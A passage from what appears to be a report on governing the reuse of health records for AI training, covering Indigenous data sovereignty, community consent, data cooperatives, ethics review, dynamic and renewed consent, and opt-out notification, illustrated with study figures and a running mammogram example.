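- **Ethics:** Indigenous peoples' rights and wellbeing should come first at every stage, from collection to reuse.

First Nations in Canada use an older set of principles called OCAP, which stands for ownership, control, access and possession. Possession is the most practical of the four, because a First Nation that physically holds the data can refuse a request without relying on a university. In New Zealand, the Māori data sovereignty network Te Mana Raraunga holds that Māori should govern Māori data, including data the government or a company has collected. On this view, the researcher who shared New Zealand chest X-rays worldwide would have needed Māori approval for images of Māori patients, even though a university committee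 had approved the work.

The two US reports adopt part of this approach. Hospitals that submit data on American Indians or Alaska Natives would have to explain how they involved tribal leaders in decisions about the data. NORC also wants partnership with Indigenous peoples on synthetic data, because the existing data mostly record negative outcomes and a model could reproduce that bias. But the reporting requirement falls short of the CARE principle of authority to control, which would require that tribal leaders be able to say no, because a hospital could meet the requirement by describing a single meeting.

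Community control also has drawbacks. Researchers may have to negotiate with dozens of tribes for one dataset, and some researchers might leave Indigenous patients out to save time. A model trained without their records could work less well for them. Supporters can reply that inclusion has not always helped Indigenous people, and that tribes with real power over the data could insist on a model that works for their members.

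### Who speaks for a community?

A tribal government can answer a request on behalf of its members because they have a recognised way to choose and replace it. Most groups in health data, such as people with diabetes or a city's Somali residents, have no similar way to choose who speaks for them. A patient organisation can offer informed views, but it may represent mainly people who are well educated or very ill, and some organisations receive money from drug companies.

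Adebamowo and colleagues suggest that a group should have a formal say only when researchers can foresee claims about the group, its members are reasonably identifiable, and the likely harms or benefits are more than trivial. A plausible way to represent the group should also exist or be possible to create. They add that if a group has no representatives, reviewers should record this as a problem rather than treat it as permission to go ahead, because otherwise the least organised communities would have the least protection.

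Members may also disagree with their representatives. One solution is to require both the community's agreement and each person's own consent. Someone who objects can then stay out even if the community's leaders are in favour, but someone who wants to take part cannot if the leaders refuse. For example, a woman with a rare cancer might resent a council that prevents her from helping researchers to study the disease.

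Her complaint is strongest when the project makes no claims about her community. If a model detects tumours without using ethnicity, it's hard to see why a council should decide for her. If the project compares tribes, her data would help produce findings about her relatives and neighbours, so they also have a stake in the decision. A veto limited to research about the group would respect her interests and theirs better than a general veto, although a committee would have to watch for projects that move from one kind of research to the other.

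### Data cooperatives

In a data cooperative, people voluntarily pool control of their data. MIDATA, a non-profit Swiss cooperative founded in 2015, lets people store copies of their health data in personal accounts and decide for each project whether to share them. Members also vote on how to run the organisation. A majority can set general rules, such as which companies may apply, but cannot share anyone's records without that person's consent.

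A cooperative handles disagreement more neatly than a community veto because members make their own choices and can leave. It can also negotiate with a company over prices, publication or access to the finished product, which a single patient cannot. But people have to join and keep their accounts up to date, and those who do are unlikely to be typical patients. Members also gain little control over old hospital records. The hospital still holds the woman's mammogram from 2016, even if she puts a copy in her own account.

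### Are committees good enough?

Critics of this system argue that committees approve projects too early, before developers have decided what a model should predict and who may buy it. Ongoing review could address this. Since July 2026, the University of Michigan's *Institutional Review Board Oversight Policy* (2026) has stated that the university's central biorepository operates under initial and continuing ethics review. NORC recommends auditing access logs, violations and appeals at least once a year, then publishing a report.

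An audit can only find uses that leave a trace. *From Donor to Discovery and Diagnosis* (Neamțu, Barna and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 2,663 biobanks in which 41% of publications that used a biobank did not cite it. If biobanks cannot reliably find out which papers used their data, they will probably find it harder still to trace commercial models, whose developers may publish nothing. Logs from a secure environment are more reliable than users' own reports, which is a good reason to keep the data there. Ryan and colleagues would make such logs mandatory.

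Committees may also lack expertise, since someone who can judge a drug trial may not know whether a model could memorise patients' records. Specialist panels like the one in Durham can help, because one reviewer can check the statistics while another considers what patients would want. Small hospitals may struggle to find such reviewers, but they could share a panel or use common templates. In the United States, the National Institutes of Health has proposed harmonised requirements for protecting research participants' data. PRIM&R (2026), an association for research ethics professionals, submitted recommendations on these requirements in March.

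Conflicts of interest are harder to solve. At Michigan, companies pay a transfer fee of at least $5,000 and, where applicable, the market value of the data, so the review committee helps to decide whether the university earns money. The university lists its head of technology transfer, whose office works with companies, as a member. Someone who understands contracts may spot bad terms that others miss, and these arrangements do not show that the committee favours companies. However, the National Academy of Medicine's account mentions patient members only as a future aim. The committee's approvals would be more convincing if it added patients, published its decisions and excluded members with a stake in a deal.

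Finally, ethics committees may never see privately funded research. A US company that pays for its own work often falls outside the Common Rule and may not need a committee's approval. A hospital can partly solve this by making review a condition of access to its data, as Michigan and the German biobanks do for companies. This works only while the company needs the hospital's data. A company that trains a model on conversations with its own chatbot can avoid both committee review and a hospital's access contract.

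## Renewed consent and dynamic consent

Committees cannot see when patients change their minds, so a hospital that wants to know has to ask the patients. It can seek renewed consent when an earlier permission expires, or when the law or the use of the data changes. It can also offer dynamic consent, which lets patients manage their choices through an online account.

### How long consent lasts

Broad consent in the United States can last indefinitely. HIPAA normally requires a patient's authorisation to release her records to have an expiry date or event, but for research it is enough to write "none". She can therefore sign once and give researchers access to everything her doctors record for the rest of her life. EU law does not prohibit this either if the original consent was valid. The European Health Data Space will put time limits on research permits, but these apply to each project,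 not to a patient's consent.

In 2025 three scholars of law and medicine in the United States and Ireland gave the example of a healthy 25-year-old who donates a blood sample to a biobank. The donor has nothing sensitive on file and sees little risk in letting researchers follow the donor's health records. Years later the records include a mental illness, drug use, a sexually transmitted infection or domestic violence. The donor might now refuse, but nobody asks, and few people remember a form they signed decades ago.

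The donor can still withdraw, but only by remembering the form and contacting the biobank. *From consent to participatory governance*, an interview study about stem cell research, uses a "duration criterion" for consent, under which people need a "real and meaningful opportunity to reassess" it for as long as they take part. A donor who consented at 25 and has to remember the form at 50 hardly has that opportunity.

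The three scholars want the United States to amend HIPAA's privacy rule so that researchers can see donors' identifiable future records only for a set period, such as five years. The biobank would then have to notify donors and ask them to renew their consent. Biobanks and ethics committees could adopt the same rule without waiting for a new law, and email makes it fairly cheap to contact people. The Düsseldorf clinic's five-year consent form already works in much the same way.

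The scholars expect two objections from researchers. First, biobanks will lose touch with some donors. The scholars reply that a biobank would keep the samples and records it already has and lose only newer information. Second, some donors will refuse to renew consent, which would make the collection less useful for following health over time. The scholars reply that people have always had the right to leave research, and that a loss of scientific value cannot override that right.

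The first reply is only partly convincing. Researchers want later records to see who became ill. A blood sample from 2016 is much less useful for training a model to predict cancer if nobody knows whether the donor developed it. The second reply is stronger, but it covers only people who say no. Someone who never opens the email has not exercised a right to leave, yet under the proposal researchers would also lose access to that person's new records.

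Another way to protect the 25-year-old, besides an expiry date, is to limit which data researchers can see. UK Biobank's volunteers agree to indefinite access to their records, but the biobank collects only coded entries about their health, not doctors' letters or notes. This removes many embarrassing details, though the codes still reveal diagnoses such as depression. Patients could also seal off categories such as mental or reproductive health, so that researchers would need additional consent to open them. Sealing would protect the sensitive information and leave researchers the rest, but the idea has had little support in the United States.

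### Finding people and asking again

Re-consent starts with finding people, which can take months. *Re-contacting participants for inclusion in the database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP)* describes how researchers asked participants in three lung cancer studies to let them share data through a US government database:

1. They posted a letter and a new consent form.
2. If the form had not come back after a month, an interviewer telephoned, trying mornings, afternoons, evenings and Saturdays for two to three months.
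3. If the number was wrong, the interviewer tried others on file.
4. If the person had lost the letter or never received it, the team confirmed the address and sent another.

Where possible, the person who had interviewed a participant for the original study also made the call. A hospital that had to call 200,000 women could hardly do the same.

Some organisations do not know whom they need to ask for consent. A cancer biobank described in *Documenting participant Consent in archival records* had to search paper files for proof of consent, because before 2019 patients signed a single copy and staff sometimes sent it to the patient's chart instead of the laboratory. Re-consent seemed ideal for people with no form on file, but many early forms had not included ethics approval to contact them again, so the biobank planned to approach those who still came to follow-up clinics. Many had already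 signed a newer form at such a visit. Renewing consent at clinic visits is cheap and friendly, but it misses patients who have recovered, moved or died.

Follow-up studies give a rough idea of how many people would answer a request for renewed consent. *Young Adults with a History of Residential Youth Care* reports on 400 people who had agreed to further contact. The researchers reached 302 of them, and 157 gave new consent and took part. Only 65 refused. Ten had died, and the other 168 could not be found or never completed the forms.

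The result of a renewal exercise therefore depends heavily on how researchers interpret silence. They would have kept 157 of the 400 people if they had counted silence as refusal, and 325 if they had counted it as continued permission. A simple renewal would probably lose fewer people, since the study also asked them to complete a survey, and this group is unusually hard to reach.

People who don't answer one request may also answer a later one. In *Third Follow-Up of the Study on Occupational Allergy Risks (SOLAR III)*, German researchers contacted 3,053 people who had earlier agreed to further contact. Since then, 14 had withdrawn that agreement, but 1,359 answered the questionnaire, or 47% of those the researchers could still approach. Of those who answered, 216 had skipped the previous round. A biobank that deleted people's data after one unanswered letter would have lost the data of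 all 216.

Losses compound when consent expires repeatedly. If 80% of donors renewed every five years and nobody returned after lapsing, about 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) would remain after 15 years. The remaining donors are unlikely to be typical. In the allergy study, 56% answered in Dresden but only 39% in Munich. Biobanks also start with a self-selected group. Hathcock, Kirt and colleagues (2020) report in *Characteristics Associated With Recruitment and Re-contact in Mayo Clinic Biobank* that fewer than one in five of the 272,102 patients invited to join agreed.

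One compromise would be to pause access to new records when someone doesn't answer, keep using the old data, and try again later. This would allow for the possibility that the person objects without treating a wrong address as a refusal. But the woman with the mammogram has given no earlier research consent that could continue. If she doesn't answer the hospital's letter about the company, the hospital has to leave her image out unless it has a waiver or another legal basis.

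### How dynamic consent works

Dynamic consent is meant to avoid these searches by keeping a channel to each person open from the start. *Dynamic Consent for Secondary Use of Health Data* (Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for Europe with three stages, which are administration, decision and enforcement. The design is based on a review of law and technology, and nobody has tested the whole system.

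In the administration stage, the person logs in with a secure digital identity, such as the identity wallet the EU is introducing. She sees a request and chooses what to allow. Software then turns her choices into a structured record that other computers can read. The usual format is the Consent resource in FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), HL7's standard for exchanging health data.

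The blog post *Consent about AI* (2026) shows how such a record can cover AI. Each entry permits or denies a purpose identified by a standard code.

| The patient's choice | Entry type | Purpose code | Added limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI may help doctors decide on her treatment | Permit | TREATDS | None |
| Nobody may train AI on her data | Deny | MLTRAINING | None |
| Developers may train AI on her data without identifiers | Permit | MLTRAINING | Remove identifiers first |

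A patient can therefore accept AI in her own care but refuse to let her data be used for training, two choices that a paper form may well combine. An entry can also name a particular AI system, but then she would need a new entry for every new system. The purpose code avoids this, though on its own it does not distinguish a university from a company, so a hospital that asks about them separately must record that distinction too.

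In the design by Ferreira and colleagues, the system stores the full record in a database and puts a fingerprint of it, a short code calculated from its contents, on a shared ledger that nobody can easily alter. An auditor can then check whether someone has changed the record. Keeping health data off the ledger reduces, but doesn't eliminate, the conflict with people's right to have their data erased.

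The decision stage begins when someone requests data. A program confirms that the consent record is genuine and current, compares it with the stated purpose and checks any other legal conditions. It then issues a digital token that permits the use, permits it with conditions or refuses it. For a request covering 200,000 mammograms, it would do this for each woman and produce a list of the images the company may use.

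This check relies on the company stating its purpose honestly. If the company describes model training as ordinary research, a refusal filed under MLTRAINING may not stop the request. *Consent about AI* points out that health systems already depend on this kind of trust for other requests. A hospital could reduce the risk by having its data access committee assign the code after reading the application.

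Codes can also describe the consent for a collection of data. Neamțu and colleagues recommend that biobanks record the scope of consent when they collect a sample, using the Data Use Ontology, a standard vocabulary for permitted research uses. Staff can then find suitable collections before checking individual participants' choices.

In the enforcement stage, a secure environment checks the token, lets the researchers run the permitted analysis and logs what they do. If the person later changes her choice, the consent system notifies the other systems, which should then block further use. This works best if the data never leave the secure environment, because the hospital then needs to change access in only one place.

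Copies held elsewhere are harder to control. *A user-driven consent platform for health data sharing in digital health applications* (Brückner, Dridi and colleagues, 2025) describes a German prototype that handles this by contract. The platform stores people's choices but not their health data. When someone withdraws consent, it notifies the health app, which must stop using the data immediately. The app's provider must also ensure that any company it gave the data to follows the person's choice.

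A contract creates a duty and provides someone to sue, but each company in the chain still has to pass on the withdrawal and find the right record. Finding the record is impossible once the images are anonymised. Ferreira and colleagues note that the GDPR does not specify how to pass a withdrawal through such a chain. Many health systems also still store consent as scanned forms that software cannot check reliably.

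### One mammogram and two changes

Suppose the hospital has found the woman from the mammogram example and she has opened an account. In 2026 she allows universities and companies to train AI on her image. The table shows how two possible events in 2028 would affect this record. In one, she decides she no longer wants to help companies. In the other, her view stays the same, but a new law requires separate consent for commercial AI training, and her 2026 answer covered universities and companies together.

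| Stage | She changes her mind | The law changes |
|---|---|---|
| Administration | She logs in and refuses companies; the system keeps the old entry with its dates | The hospital searches for records without a separate answer about companies and asks those patients for one |
| Decision | The program refuses the next company that requests her image but still permits universities | The program treats the missing answer as a refusal until she replies |
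| Enforcement | The secure environment blocks companies' access, and the hospital notifies any company with a copy | The hospital does the same for every patient who has not answered, possibly thousands at once |

Neither event automatically changes a model that a company finished training in 2027.

The system handles the change of law better than a paper archive would, because staff can count the affected patients with a single search instead of comparing a dozen versions of a form. But the hospital still depends on patients to reply. If half the women ignore the message, it cannot give their images to companies.

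If the law were loosened in 2028 so that companies no longer needed consent, the hospital could legally switch off the check, even for women who had refused. The record would at least show who had refused, so the hospital would have to decide openly whether to honour their answers.

One of the first working dynamic consent systems resulted from a change in law. Italy's 2003 privacy code required specific consent and renewed consent for new studies. Researchers planning CHRIS, a long-term health study in South Tyrol in northern Italy, thought it would be too expensive to keep asking participants for new consent. Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues (2022), in *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study*, explain how the team instead combined broad consent to several research areas with an online account, regular information and choices that participants could change.

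### How often people change their choices

CHRIS recruited 13,393 adults between 2011 and 2018. In that period 22 of them, about one in 600, changed their choices. Half of the changes came within 18 days of the original consent, although one came more than five years later. The most common change concerned whether to hear about incidental health findings. Of all participants, 99.7% had agreed to transfers of coded data to research partners and 98.6% to databases open to other scientists.

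These figures suggest that studies can offer flexible consent without losing much of their data. They are weaker evidence that participants' views stayed the same, because someone could have changed her mind but forgotten about the account or not cared enough to log in. In a 2014 survey, Mascalzoni and colleagues found that participants valued being able to change their choices, even though so few did.

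Mackenzie's Mission, an Australian programme, tested couples for their chance of having a child with a severe genetic condition. In *Individuals’ preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing*, Haas, Madelli and colleagues (2026) analysed the consent choices of 18,212 participants. Participants could answer ten optional questions about future use of their samples and data, such as whether companies could use them. Only 23.5% answered them, and the rest gave broad consent on another page.

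The low figure partly reflects the website's design. The main portal listed the page of questions as an optional dashboard item, and 91% of the people who left the questions blank there never opened the page. A different version took 86 people through the page during enrolment, and 87% of them answered at least one question. People who skipped the page on the dashboard had therefore not necessarily decided that broad consent was best.

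This matters for commercial AI because, among people who answered, 78% allowed universities to use their samples and data, but only 34% allowed companies. People who look for detailed settings may be warier than the rest, but many who never opened the settings page might also have refused companies if they had been asked.

All 1,785 changes to answers came from 282 people. In 1,429 cases (80%), the person replaced "unsure" with "yes" or "no" rather than reversing an earlier answer. Only 168 changes went from "yes" to "no", and 81 went the other way. On most questions, people who had been unsure usually settled on "yes", but on use by companies, 98 settled on "no" and 44 on "yes".

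Timing also mattered. About 60% of the changes in the portal came within an hour of the first answer, probably in the same sitting. Later changes often followed an event:

- In the week after receiving their test results, 42 people made 202 changes.
- After an email warned that the portal would close in 92 days and their choices would become final, 43 people made 219 changes.
- In the week after news of a data breach at a health insurer, one person changed five answers, all to share less.

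The first two results support the case for scheduled reminders. People have to remember a permanent settings page to use it, while a message with a deadline prompted some of them to review their choices. Test results may have a similar effect because they change what someone's data reveal. A hospital could ask for consent again after a major diagnosis, although it would need to time the request tactfully.

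Neither project shows that dynamic consent works better than a good conventional form. Ferreira and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation of the Australian portal's software, which found no significant advantage in engagement or understanding among a small group of people with genetic heart conditions. Neamțu and colleagues summarise a 2025 rapid review that found greater autonomy, better engagement and retention, and more efficient administration. The review also found consent fatigue and unequal digital access, and most systems were still pilots.

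### Consent fatigue

People who receive too many consent requests may start agreeing without reading them. *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments* compares this to the way people click through online privacy notices. Someone who approves forty studies a year this way has formally given forty specific consents, but may understand less of what they agreed to than someone who carefully read one broad consent form.

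Mascalzoni and colleagues reply that this fear rests on a misconception, because CHRIS keeps people informed without overwhelming them and respects their preferences about contact. This is true of CHRIS, but its participants consent to research areas and rules and then adjust a few settings, rather than approving every study. Its experience therefore shows that a dynamic system can avoid fatigue by making few requests, but not whether people would read a stream of separate requests to train AI models.

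Many people say they want such requests. *Public preferences towards data management and governance in Swiss biobanks* reports a survey of 5,086 people about a hypothetical biobank:

| Preference | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Asked for consent to each new project | 39.0% |
| Depends on the type of project | 29.4% |
| Asked only once | 17.7% |
| Unsure | 13.8% |

The people who wanted to be asked about each project were also less willing to contribute data than those who wanted to be asked once. Asking for control in a survey is easy, and the Australian figures suggest that fewer people use it when it takes extra clicks. But the 29.4% who said it depends on the project may have the most practical answer, since a hospital could ask only about uses that people are likely to disagree about.

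One proposal is a preference profile, in which a person states general wishes once, such as yes to universities and no to companies, and the system applies them to later requests. The German prototype lets people import their general preferences into each new app they install, but they have to confirm them each time. *The European Health Data Space and biobanking in Europe* describes "meta-consent", in which people choose how they want to be asked in different situations. For example, someone might give broad consent for cancer research but choose to be asked separately about any commercial use.

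Profiles save time, but they can become just as outdated as an old consent form. Permission given to companies in 2026 might cover a kind of AI product that nobody had imagined then. Profiles would work better with an expiry date and an exception for uses that differ greatly from those the person had in mind.

Another proposal is to keep consent broad but explain it regularly. *Broad consent for biobanks is best* argues for broad consent, provided it is also "deep", and questions whether dynamic consent can deliver the autonomy its supporters promise. The app that van Gils-Schmidt and colleagues propose takes a similar approach, which they call "dynamic broad consent" because patients do not have to approve each study.

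O’Dea, Naz and colleagues (2026), in *Building the foundations for global data banking in digital phenotyping*, apply a mixture of these ideas to data from phones and wearables that may reveal signs of depression or anxiety. Their proposed system would work like this:

1. People give one explicit consent when they join, with separate choices about sharing, under published rules on access, security and permitted research.
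2. Every year researchers summarise their projects and report any new privacy risks.
3. If the scope of a project or its access approvals change, people receive an update and can opt out.
4. If researchers want to process the data in a new way, for example to develop a new AI model, people can update, pause or withdraw their permission.

This approach is sensible because routine studies continue while people get a say on larger changes. But the fourth step needs a stricter definition. Research groups may develop new models every month, and if each one triggers a fresh choice, people will be asked as often as under study-by-study consent. A databank could ask again only when a model has a new purpose, a new commercial user or a noticeably higher privacy risk.

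Under this approach, the woman would not be asked for consent again when a university uses her mammogram to improve its tumour detector, but she would be asked when a company wants to use it for a detector it plans to sell. The hospital would also need someone other than the developer to decide which case applies, and the existing committees could do that.

### Cost and unequal access

Dynamic consent requires secure logins, databases, staff and links to every system that holds the data, and Ferreira and colleagues list cost among the main barriers. But digital tools can also save money. When the CHRIS study replaced its staff's spoken introduction with a film, the time staff spent explaining the study fell from about 20 minutes per person to five, and they noticed fewer basic questions. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the team used the existing platform to contact more than 4,000 people quickly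 about a new study.

In *Transparency and ongoing communication with participants in brain organoid research*, a working group on brain organoids (small models of brain tissue grown from donated cells) judged the evidence too weak to recommend dynamic consent widely. The group worried about the cost and about unpredictable withdrawals disrupting research. It also predicted that scientists would avoid cell lines from donors with dynamic consent.

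If AI developers behaved in the same way, their training data would come from patients who had signed old broad consent forms and would leave out those with the most control over their data. Hospitals could prevent some of this by offering the same consent system to all new patients. They could also freeze the dataset for each training run and apply later consent changes only to the next run, so that developers would know what to expect.

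Online consent can also exclude people without reliable internet access or digital skills. *Equitable Participation in Biobanks* points out that remote Australian communities may lack the necessary networks, although discussions often focus on older people. In South Tyrol, internet use rose from about 60% of the population in 2010 to 79% in 2018, but older CHRIS participants still found the platform harder to use. CHRIS therefore provided paper information, let people change their choices by telephone and had staff help them with the online form at the study centre.

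These alternatives should be standard, or elderly and poorer patients may be missing from the training data. The Australian study can't show how large this problem is, because its participants were mostly comfortable with technology. Of those who set detailed preferences, 40% had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, a share similar to that in the rest of the cohort but higher than the 32% in the general population.

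### When someone cannot answer, or can answer for the first time

Re-consent and dynamic consent are better suited to changes in the person than any other mechanism for handling old health data, because they let people report things that no record shows. They can also deal with new laws and uses if someone notices the change and asks the person about it. Both mechanisms require the person to be able to answer.

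CHRIS deals with part of this problem by asking participants in advance what should happen to their data and samples if they die or lose the capacity to decide. About 86% chose to leave them available for research within the limits of their consent, 9% wanted them anonymised and 5% wanted them destroyed. If the study had assumed that everyone wanted research to continue, it would have been wrong about roughly one person in seven. If the woman from the mammogram example had answered such a question in 2016, the hospital would have some guidance if she developed dementia, though she might not have imagined a company training AI on her scan.

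Neamțu and colleagues describe the accepted best practice for biobanks that hold children's data. The biobank gets permission from the parents, and agreement from the child if the child is old enough, then contacts the child again when they reach adulthood. At a minimum, it should notify the new adult and offer a chance to opt out. This is hard to organise because the only address on file may be one the parents gave fifteen years earlier.

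## Notification and the right to opt out

A hospital that notifies patients and lets them opt out can include hundreds of thousands of records in an AI project fairly quickly because, unlike with re-consent, it does not have to wait for each patient to agree. How much choice patients get depends on whether the notice reaches them and how easily they can opt out.

### How a notification regime works

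If the hospital used an opt-out for the company's request for mammograms, it could take these steps:

1. The request triggers a notice, because patients have not heard about this use.
2. The hospital sends the notice, since it has the women's addresses and the company should not.
3. The notice names the company and explains which images it wants, what it plans to build and how to object.
4. Each woman has a set time, say six weeks, to object online, by telephone or on a prepaid card.
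5. The hospital flags the records of everyone who objects and leaves their images out of the dataset.

The timing of notice matters most for old data. A hospital that gives notice only at admission cannot describe an AI project that has not been planned yet. France's national health data platform, the Plateforme des données de santé (PDS), notifies patients later, when their data is already in a database. Its notice, *Mise à disposition de bases de données à l'Entrepôt de la PDS* (2026), explains that their data could be useful beyond its original purpose and that other researchers will get access to a copy unless the patients object.

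The deadline for opting out can be short. For *Predictors of Acute Chest Syndrome Following Vaso-Occlusive Crisis*, a study of children with sickle cell disease in French Guiana, researchers mailed individual notices and gave families one month to object. After that, families could still withdraw until the researchers locked the database. But the researchers also included children whose letters came back as undeliverable, because many families had moved and the hospital had lost touch with them. Including these children made the dataset more complete, but their families had no real opportunity to object.

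An objection has to reach every system that supplies data to researchers. At Rennes University Hospital in France, one department collects objections and records them in the database that holds patients' identities. The software then leaves those patients out whenever staff create a dataset for a study, as Riou, El Azzouzi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Ensuring General Data Protection Regulation Compliance and Security*. This step would not by itself remove patients from datasets that staff had already created. In its leaflet *Mes droits* (2026), the Health Data Hub tells French patients that an objection prevents any use or storage of their data for research, except in special cases.

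Notification can work fairly well when the rules or the use of the data change, because a new law or project gives the hospital a reason to write to patients. It works less well when a patient's own condition changes, because if silence counts as agreement, a letter does not protect someone who has developed dementia.

### Public notices, individual notices and opt-outs

Organisations can notify people publicly or individually, and before or after they use the data. They can offer an opt-out with either a public or an individual notice.

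| Arrangement | How people find out | What they can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public notice | A website, poster or general leaflet | Learn about the use if they come across the notice | Few people go looking for it |
| Individual notice | A letter, email or message in a patient portal | Learn about the use and ask questions | Addresses go out of date, and people may not read the message |
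| Notice after use | A message or published report once the work has begun | Complain, or object to later uses if the rules allow | It comes too late to keep their data out |
| Notice with an opt-out | Any public or individual route, before the use | Refuse | The organisation treats silence as permission |

Hospitals often notify patients in several ways. For *Impact of Regional Block Failure in Ambulatory Hand Surgery on Patient Management*, researchers in Paris relied on notices on two hospital websites, in the welcome booklet and at the end of reports on hospital stays. A patient who read one would learn that researchers might use their data and how to object, but would not necessarily learn about this particular study.

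Notice can still be worthwhile after the data has been used. It lets patients and journalists challenge a project, and a hospital may choose its partners more carefully if it expects to publish their names.

### The four CIOMS conditions

CIOMS sets four conditions for an opt-out in Guideline 22 of its *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-related Research Involving Humans* (2016), which covers data from the internet and digital tools:

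1. People need to be aware that the opt-out exists.
2. They need sufficient information.
3. Someone has to tell them that they can withdraw their data.
4. They must have a genuine possibility to object.

CIOMS repeats these conditions in Guideline 12 for data from routine care, such as the woman's mammogram. It also requires researchers to get explicit consent, not just offer an opt-out, if the research involves more than minimal risk, uses "controversial or high-impact techniques" or takes place where people are especially vulnerable. A research ethics committee decides whether this applies, and could reasonably find that training a commercial AI model is controversial enough to require consent.

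The table applies the four conditions to AP-HP's *Protection des données personnelles* (2021), a general privacy notice from the public hospital group in Paris.

| Condition | What AP-HP offers | Does it meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | A general notice about personal data | Doubtful; patients have to notice and read it |
| Sufficient information | Four possible legal bases, which apply "depending on the case" | Only partly; this list does not tell a patient which one covers research on her scan |
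| Being told that data can be withdrawn | A right to object at any time, listed with several other rights | Mostly, though the right to object is easy to miss |
| Genuine possibility to object | A letter by post to the hospital or the professional who treated the patient | Weakly; writing a letter takes far more effort than doing nothing |

A notice can better meet the third condition by covering only the right to object, as CHU de Nice's *Exercer votre droit d'opposition au traitement de données personnelles de santé* (2026) does. It tells patients that the right applies only in certain cases, and the first case it lists is the hospital's data warehouse, a database of care records for reuse. This is clearer than a general list of rights, but it helps only patients who see it.

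### How many people notice

France's data protection authority approved AP-HP's data warehouse in 2017. Nine years later, the hospital group surveyed patients through its online portal (*Enquête auprès des patients pour mesurer leur degré d'information sur leurs données*, 2026). Of the 554 people who completed the survey, 72 (13%) had heard of the warehouse, the same share as the year before. Only 18 had learned about it from documents they received at admission or during their care.

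56% of the respondents thought that information about how their data was used was easy to find. Patients may be satisfied with a notice because they do not know what they have missed. Only 125 of the 554 respondents knew how to exercise their rights, and 31 had exercised them. The respondents had logged in to a portal and chosen to answer questions about data, so awareness among all patients may be lower.

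AP-HP also used the survey to teach patients about their rights. Another 153 people started it but did not finish, and most of them stopped around the page that explained secondary use. Those who finished took about four minutes, so the dropouts suggest that patients may not read a long notice.

*From opt-out to opt-in consent for secondary use of medical data* (Lutomski and Manders, 2024) cites an unpublished check at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands. It found that about nine in ten patients did not know about secondary use, and therefore did not know that they could opt out. In an earlier Dutch study, *A trial of consent procedures for future research*, 73% of the control group had not seen the information in the hospital's general leaflet or did not remember reading it.

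People may not read a notice even if it is in a letter they need to open. *Patient-initiated recruitment for clinical research* evaluated a statement about research participation in a hospital's letters to outpatients. Only 15% of participants noticed it. Some said they used the letter mainly to check the date and time of their appointment. When participants did read the statement, 63% found it a little or very unclear.

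### What better information changes

A randomised trial in six Dutch hospitals compared three ways of handling leftover tissue from 1,319 patients. Rebers, Vermeulen and colleagues (2016), in *A Randomised Controlled Trial of Consent Procedures*, assigned patients to one of these groups:

- **Opt-out:** Staff said nothing about research, though some hospitals mentioned it in a general leaflet.
- **Opt-out plus:** Staff explained the research in about a minute and handed over a leaflet with a form for objecting.
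- **Informed consent:** Staff gave the same explanation, but patients had to return a form to say yes.

| Result | Opt-out | Opt-out plus | Informed consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew that the hospital might store their tissue | 30% | 71% | 71% |
| Felt well or very well informed | 31% | 69% | 71% |
| Tissue available for research | 100% | 99.8% | 60.7% |

A minute of conversation and a leaflet thus informed patients roughly as well as a consent procedure did. Only half the patients completed the questionnaire on awareness, so the figures may be too high for all three groups. But the large difference between the groups suggests that hospitals could meet the first CIOMS condition much better than they usually do.

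Only one of the 434 patients in the opt-out plus group returned the form for objecting. In the informed consent group, one person refused and 172 never returned their forms. Most of those 172 probably had no strong objection, so silence should not all be counted as refusal, or all as agreement. Across the three groups, about 2% of those who answered the questionnaire, or roughly 13 people, said that researchers could not use their tissue, but only two of the 1,319 patients had formally refused.

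The trial concerned tissue for medical research, which Dutch patients widely support. It did not test how people would respond to a notice that a company would train AI on their records, and more people might well object to that.

### Why a low opt-out rate does not show agreement

Suppose a health service notifies one million people that it will use their records to train AI. Only 300,000 read the notice, and 30,000 of them object, but only half of those who object complete the form. The health service records 15,000 opt-outs, a rate of 1.5%. It might then announce that 98.5% of patients support the project, although that figure includes 700,000 people who did not read the notice and 15,000 who objected but did not complete the form.

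Yet 10% of the people who knew about the project objected to it. If the other 700,000 would have objected at the same rate, 100,000 people in total did not want the health service to use their records this way, and 85,000 of them are in the dataset anyway.

The recorded rate also depends heavily on the design of the notice and the form. In every case in the next table, 10% of the people who read the notice object.

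| Share who read the notice | Share of objectors who complete the form | Recorded opt-outs |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 1.5% |
| 60% | 50% | 3% |
| 30% | 100% | 3% |
| 60% | 100% | 6% |

The opt-out rate is a poor measure of public opinion unless the health service also publishes how many people read the notice and how many gave up on the form. The health service could quadruple the rate without changing anyone's opinion, or keep it low by making the form hard to find.

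Radboud has some evidence on whether people who do not read a notice differ from those who do. In January 2020, the hospital replaced its opt-out with a question to every new patient. Staff later tried to telephone 700 patients who had not answered. Of the 363 who then gave an answer, 47 (13%) refused, compared with 11% of all patients who answered during the evaluation. The patients who had been silent were therefore about as likely to object as everyone else. Many had missed the question or thought they had already consented.

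### How opt-outs affect the data

Researchers often prefer an opt-out because it gives them more complete data. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 15 studies of consent to reuse health records. In the only study that compared the two approaches directly, Australian researchers randomly assigned mothers to opt-in or opt-out consent before linking their children's vaccination and hospital records. Of the mothers asked to opt in, 21% agreed, while 95.6% of those offered an opt-out stayed in.

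Even a small number of missing people can skew a dataset if they differ from those included. In the Australian study, mothers who opted in had more education and higher incomes than those who did not, while the opt-out produced no significant differences on either measure. In a New Zealand breast cancer registry that asked for consent, 13% of the patients without recorded consent had cancer that had spread to other parts of the body, compared with 3% of those who consented. An AI model trained only on data from the patients who consented would have too few examples of advanced cancer.

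An opt-out does not completely remove selection bias. Only two of the 15 studies in the review examined opt-outs, and in one of them, from the United States, people who objected were more likely to be 60 or older. The review contains no evidence on how opt-outs affect the ethnic mix of a dataset.

Radboud's figures give a rough idea. The first column of percentages shows the share of people who agreed when the hospital asked. The last column shows the share who would have remained if it had kept the data of everyone who did not answer.

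| Patients | Agreed | Refused | Did not answer | Would remain under an opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 65% | 8% | 27% | 92% |
| Aged 80 or over | 54% | 6% | 40% | 94% |
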